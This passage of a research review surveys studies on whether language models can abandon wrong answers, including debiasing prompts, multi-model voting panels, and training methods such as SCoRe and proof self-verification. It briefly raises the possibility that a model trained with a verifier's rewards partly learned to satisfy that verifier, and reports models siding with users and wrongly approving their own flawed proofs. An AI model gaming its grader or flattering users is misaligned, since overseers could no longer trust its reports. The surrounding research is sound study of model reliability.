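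Explanations also affect people who use AI systems. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law school entrance exam questions with advice from an AI system. They were more likely to accept the advice when it came with an explanation, whether or not the advice was right. The advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

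Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer even when the extra text did not make the answer more accurate. The panel of models similarly preferred whichever answer had more text supporting it.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues likewise found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies or the answer came with sources. The case for Vladivostok has no inconsistencies to warn people, because its reasons are all true.

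## What helps a model give up a wrong answer?

A developer can improve the review of a wrong answer by changing what the reviewer sees, choosing a different reviewer, or training the model. If one of these methods works, that doesn't necessarily mean the model's justifications were preventing the correction, because the method may also have added information or given the model another try. The best evidence that they were would come from removing the justifications and changing nothing else.

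### Changing what the reviewer sees

The simplest option is to leave the text in place and tell the model to disregard it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested such instructions on GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5 7B, though they told the models to disregard a person's race and gender rather than an earlier answer. The models made 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, about people of two genders and four races. Christian and Mazor compared each decision with the one the same model made when the prompt left out race and gender.

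The table gives the average gap between the two decisions in logits (the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes"). A gap of 3.85 means the odds differ by a factor of 47, but the decision may still be the same, as with probabilities of 99% and 99.98%.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
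| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only this redacted version | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from the blinded ones, even though most of the instructions reduced the average bias towards particular groups. Showing the model the answer of a copy that had never seen the information worked better. Both models usually adopted the copy's answer, which brought their decisions closer to the blinded ones than they were with no instruction.

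But a model that still sees the full conversation can overrule its blinded copy. In disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 followed its copy 79% of the time when the copy didn't know which side was the user's. It did so more often when the copy sided with the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%).

For self-correction, the equivalent is to ask a fresh copy of the model the same question without showing it the first answer or the reasons for it. That would remove any entrenchment, but the copy has the same knowledge as the original and will repeat a self-consistent error. Christian and Mazor didn't try this with earlier answers, but their results suggest that telling a model to ignore its reasons is a poor substitute for deleting them. Similarly, in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, warnings that a draft was wrong only partly undid its effect.

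A different approach lets the model see its first answer but has it restate the task before revising. In Self-Thought, a method from *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the model lists the task's variables and constraints, identifies the general type of problem, and then uses this description to write a new solution. The table shows average accuracy after one revision on five tests, which cover the Game of 24, sorting words, finding checkmate in one move, and two years of AIME problems.

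| Model | First answer | After *Self-Refine* | After restating the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 25% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 70% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69% | 61% | 72% |

The gains probably come from the model's description of the task, which spells out what a solution must satisfy and so makes solutions easier to check. That would fit the finding by Stav and colleagues that reviews help most on tasks that are easy to check. GPT-4o mini, for instance, went from solving 39% of the Game of 24 puzzles to 88%. The gains can't come from removing the first answer, because it is in the prompt both when the model restates the task and when it solves it again.

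For DeepSeek R1, restating the task worked better than *Self-Refine* in large part because the model spoiled fewer right answers. On the same puzzles, restating the task fixed 12% and spoiled 11%, whereas *Self-Refine* fixed 5% and spoiled 38%. Testing whether the first answer was still holding the models back would require comparing these results with the same restatement made without that answer.

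In a variant for weaker models, a stronger model writes the description. That adds outside information, so its success says little about entrenchment.

### Using different reviewers

Reviewers can't be misled by a model's reasons if they never read them. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao compared the answer a small model (Qwen3 4B or 8B) gave partway through its reasoning with its final answer. If the two differed, they put the question to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini without showing them either answer. If at least two of the three agreed on an answer different from both of the small model's, they used it. Otherwise, they used the panel's votes to choose between the small model's two answers.

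Shen and Yao use a quantity called the truth margin to explain why the panel should consist of different models:

$$\Delta = p - k(1-p)$$

Here *p* is the voters' average accuracy, and *k* is the share of wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer. The margin is the right answer's expected share of the vote minus that of the most popular wrong answer. All right votes go to the same answer, so a wrong answer can win only if enough voters make the same mistake.

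Suppose voters are right 40% of the time, and 90% of their wrong votes go to the same answer. That answer gets 54% of the votes and the right one gets 40%, a margin of −0.14. Adding voters then makes the right answer less likely to win. It wins 40% of the time with one voter, but only about 7% of the time with 100 independent voters. If only half of the wrong votes agree, the leading wrong answer gets 30%, the margin is +0.10, and adding voters makes the right answer more likely to win.

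Sampling the same model again changes neither *p* nor *k*, so it can't turn a negative margin positive, but adding models that make different mistakes can. Letting the voters see a wrong answer first is risky because, under the formula, any votes it attracts reduce the margin.

The panel raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 70.8% to 73.8% for Qwen3 4B and from 72.5% to 75.0% for Qwen3 8B. The method used about 2.7 and 2.6 times as many tokens as ordinary reasoning, respectively, even though only about 17% of questions went to the panel.

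Some of the improvement must come from something other than the panel. On a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 4B's two answers differed on only four, so the panel could have changed at most four results. Yet the method got 17 more questions right than ordinary reasoning did. The two runs probably differed in some other way. Without that benchmark, the 4B model's average gain falls from 3.0 points to 2.1, while the 8B model's stays at about 2.5.

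Replacing the panel with three fresh copies of Qwen3 8B gave the result most relevant to entrenchment. The table shows how often each panel chose the right answer when the model's midway and final answers differed. The questions in MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA require combining several facts.

| Questions | Three other models | Three fresh copies of Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 54.7% | 24.5% |
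| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 53.8% | 19.2% |
| MuSR | 55.8% | 51.2% |

The copies hadn't seen the earlier answers or the reasons for them either, and they still got most of the questions wrong on two of the three sets, so hiding a model's reasons is often not enough. The other models contributed knowledge or methods that Qwen3 8B lacked. At least two of them are also much more capable than Qwen3 8B, so the panel's advantage may come as much from ability as from variety.

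Shen and Yao also compared their method with one in which four models answered, read one another's answers and revised their own. The four-model method was about one point less accurate and used roughly 40% more tokens. On the puzzle about the royal family and the baskets, two models that had started with the right answer switched to the wrong one after reading the others' answers.

A model can get some benefit from acting as its own reviewer. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), researchers made models forget well-known algorithms and then asked them to rediscover the algorithms over several rounds. A small Qwen model recovered an algorithm 20.5% of the time with no reviewer, 30.1% when it reviewed itself, and 36.6% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash reviewed it. The Qwen reviewer had no extra knowledge, so diagnosing the failure as a separate step seems to have helped.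 However, this wasn't intrinsic self-correction because the model knew its attempts had failed, though it sometimes blamed the testing environment.

### Training a model to revise

Training a model on examples of it fixing its own mistakes fails for two reasons, according to Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. One is that training changes the mistakes the model makes, so it learns to fix the old errors in the examples but not its new ones. They call this distribution shift.

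The other problem, behaviour collapse, is that the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then keep it. When the researchers added examples of right answers that stayed right, one version fixed no errors and spoiled no right answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for a correct second answer, had much the same result. A model can earn that reward by improving its first answer and repeating it, so the reward does little to teach it how to revise.

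Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for its second answer while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model, so it can't succeed just by improving the first attempt. In the second, it earns rewards for both answers, plus a bonus for progress:

$$\text{bonus} = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Each *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fixing an error therefore adds *α* to the reward, spoiling a right answer subtracts *α*, and leaving the result unchanged adds nothing. The table shows the effect on two Gemini models from that period, one for maths and one for code. The last two columns are shares of all problems, not of wrong or right answers.

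| Task and model | Right at first | Right after review | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, original | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Maths, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Code, original | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Code, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

In maths, reviewing its answers lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised the trained model's by 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Changing fewer right answers to wrong ones accounted for 14.4 of those points, and fixing more wrong answers for only 1.2. The trained model had fewer errors to fix, but it fixed a larger share of them, 14.5% compared with about 10%. In code, most of the improvement came from fixing more errors, and the share fixed rose from about 17% to 32%.

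After training, the models corrected more of their errors with their first attempts still in view, so those attempts hadn't made the errors impossible to correct. But the training used answer keys and program tests to decide the rewards, and it may have taught the models better ways to solve or check problems. So the improvement doesn't show what had stopped the original models from correcting their errors.

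*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) lists several later methods that train models to check their work as they write. S3C-MATH inserts wrong steps into correct solutions and trains the model to find and fix them, while SPOC uses reinforcement learning to train the model to alternate between solving and verifying. Training on inserted steps may not teach a model to fix its own mistakes, since models already correct injected errors more easily than their own.

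### Training a model to argue against itself

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained models to argue against their own answers, much like people who consider the opposite. The model answers a question and then, in a separate context, argues against that answer, whether or not that answer is right. It then decides whether the opposing answer is correct and gives a final answer. The reward depends on the first answer, the decision and the final answer, with equal penalties for abandoning a right answer and for rejecting a valid correction.

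To test the result, the researchers had 17 challengers, including much stronger models, dispute the models' answers to 327 questions. The table shows how often the models ended on the right answer when only one side had been right.

| Who was right at first | Qwen3 8B, before → after training | Gemma 2 9B, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 53.3% → 88.9% | 25.1% → 89.5% |
| The challenger | 84.1% → 53.3% | 93.2% → 55.4% |

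After training, the models defended right answers much better, but they also resisted valid corrections far more. When the challenger was right, Qwen ended on a wrong answer 46.7% of the time, up from 15.9% before training. At these rates, the trained Qwen would do worse than the original if the challenger were right in more than about 54% of disputes.

Training made the models more selective about when to hold their position, not just more likely to hold it. Before training, Qwen's odds of holding its position were 6.0 times as high when it was right as when it was wrong. Training raised that ratio to 9.1, and raised Gemma's from 4.6 to 10.6. Final accuracy also improved against nearly all the challengers.

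The researchers also trained Qwen with SCoRe for comparison. When challenged, the trained model still gave up right answers about as often as the untrained one, so the caution a model learns from SCoRe for neutral requests doesn't seem to carry over to opposing arguments. Asking the untrained Qwen to review its answers raised its average accuracy on nine benchmarks only from 50.0% to 50.1%.

The objections used in training don't need to come from a more knowledgeable model. Qwen3 8B's average accuracy after a challenge rose by 5.9 points when it trained against its own arguments and by 5.1 points when it trained against arguments from the larger Qwen3 14B. Training with generic challenges that didn't depend on the answer raised accuracy by 2.7 points, so the content of the objections also mattered. All these methods used an answer key during training, and the experiments didn't test whether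 the model's original reasons had made its answer harder to abandon.

### Training a model to look for contrary evidence

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on a classic psychology game. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and has to discover the rule they follow by proposing other triples and learning whether each one fits. People who suspect the rule is "even numbers going up by two" tend to try 8, 10, 12, which fits both their guess and the true rule, "any increasing numbers". They could discover their mistake by trying 1, 2, 3, which fits only the true rule.

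Eleven models also favoured tests that agreed with their guesses. Prompts borrowed from research on people, such as an instruction to write a triple opposite to the last one in some respect, raised their average success from 42% to 56%. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B and 32B on tests these two models had written under that instruction, and gave them competition maths problems. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers told it so and let it retry up to five times with the earlier conversation still in view.

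| Model | AIME 2025, before → after | Beyond AIME, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 33% → 60% | 30% → 40% |
| Qwen3 32B | 73% → 80% | 52% → 54% |

These figures are the shares of problems that the models solved in at least one attempt. The 8B model's gains were statistically significant, but the 32B model's were not. The larger model may have had less room to improve.

The retries can't establish whether the smaller model became less likely to stick to its faulty reasoning. The totals include first attempts, which may have improved too. The instruction also led Qwen3 8B to write about 58% more tokens per turn in the number game, so the training may simply have taught it to reason for longer. The model was also told that its answer was wrong, so the retries didn't test whether it would doubt the answer without being told.

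### Training a model to admit flaws in a proof

A proof is a justification, so a model that checks its own proof is judging its own reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that when their model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

The verifier and the model that wrote the proof read the same argument, so the argument alone can't explain why the verifier judged it more accurately. The verifier hadn't written the proof, and it had also been specially trained to find errors. Either difference could explain the result, but Shao and colleagues didn't test them separately.

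They trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier could match those scores while inventing flaws, so they also trained a second checker to confirm that the problems it listed were real. The proof-writing model then earned a reward for its proof and for its assessment of it. For a response in the correct format, the reward was:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

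Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the model's own score for it, and *m* is the quality of the model's analysis, from 0 to 1. If the proof is worthless (*s* = 0), a model that claims it is perfect gets no reward, while one that accurately explains what is wrong gets 0.24. A model that writes a correct proof and recognizes it as correct gets 1. The model therefore gets more reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and still more for repairing it.

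After this training, the model improved its proofs over up to eight attempts when the prompt included its previous attempt and its own criticism. When it scored 32 proofs itself and chose the best, its choices were considerably better than average. The same kind of verifier that had supplied the rewards also graded both results, so the model might partly have learned to satisfy that verifier.

The competition results came from a much larger search. The model started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the top human score was 90. For the problems it didn't fully solve, it could usually identify the real flaws in its proofs.

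The same model wrote and checked all of these proofs, so a model can learn to criticize its own justifications. But its training used expert grading, and the search gave the model many more chances to find an error.

### Research systems that check and revise

Systems for mathematical research now commonly separate writing from checking. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Google's Aletheia cycles between a generator, a verifier and a reviser. It solved 6 of 10 problems in FirstProof, a set of research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published. In Danus, described in *Turing Agent* (2026), parallel workers add claims to a shared record, and an independent verifier reviews each claim. That verifier is a language model, so its approval is weaker than a formal proof check.

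Much of this success could come from repeated attempts and literature searches. Testing for entrenchment would mean giving the verifier the same proposed result with and without the argument for it, but that makes little sense when the verifier's task is to check the argument.

Finding a flaw also doesn't guarantee that a system will abandon the approach that produced it. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) describes a research system in which several AI reviewers with different roles caught many bugs. Even then, the system often made local repairs instead of trying a new direction. It may have been stuck on its original idea, or it may have had no better one, since its developers also found that it struggled to come up with new concepts. Models in the Game of 24 similarly stayed close to a failed draft.
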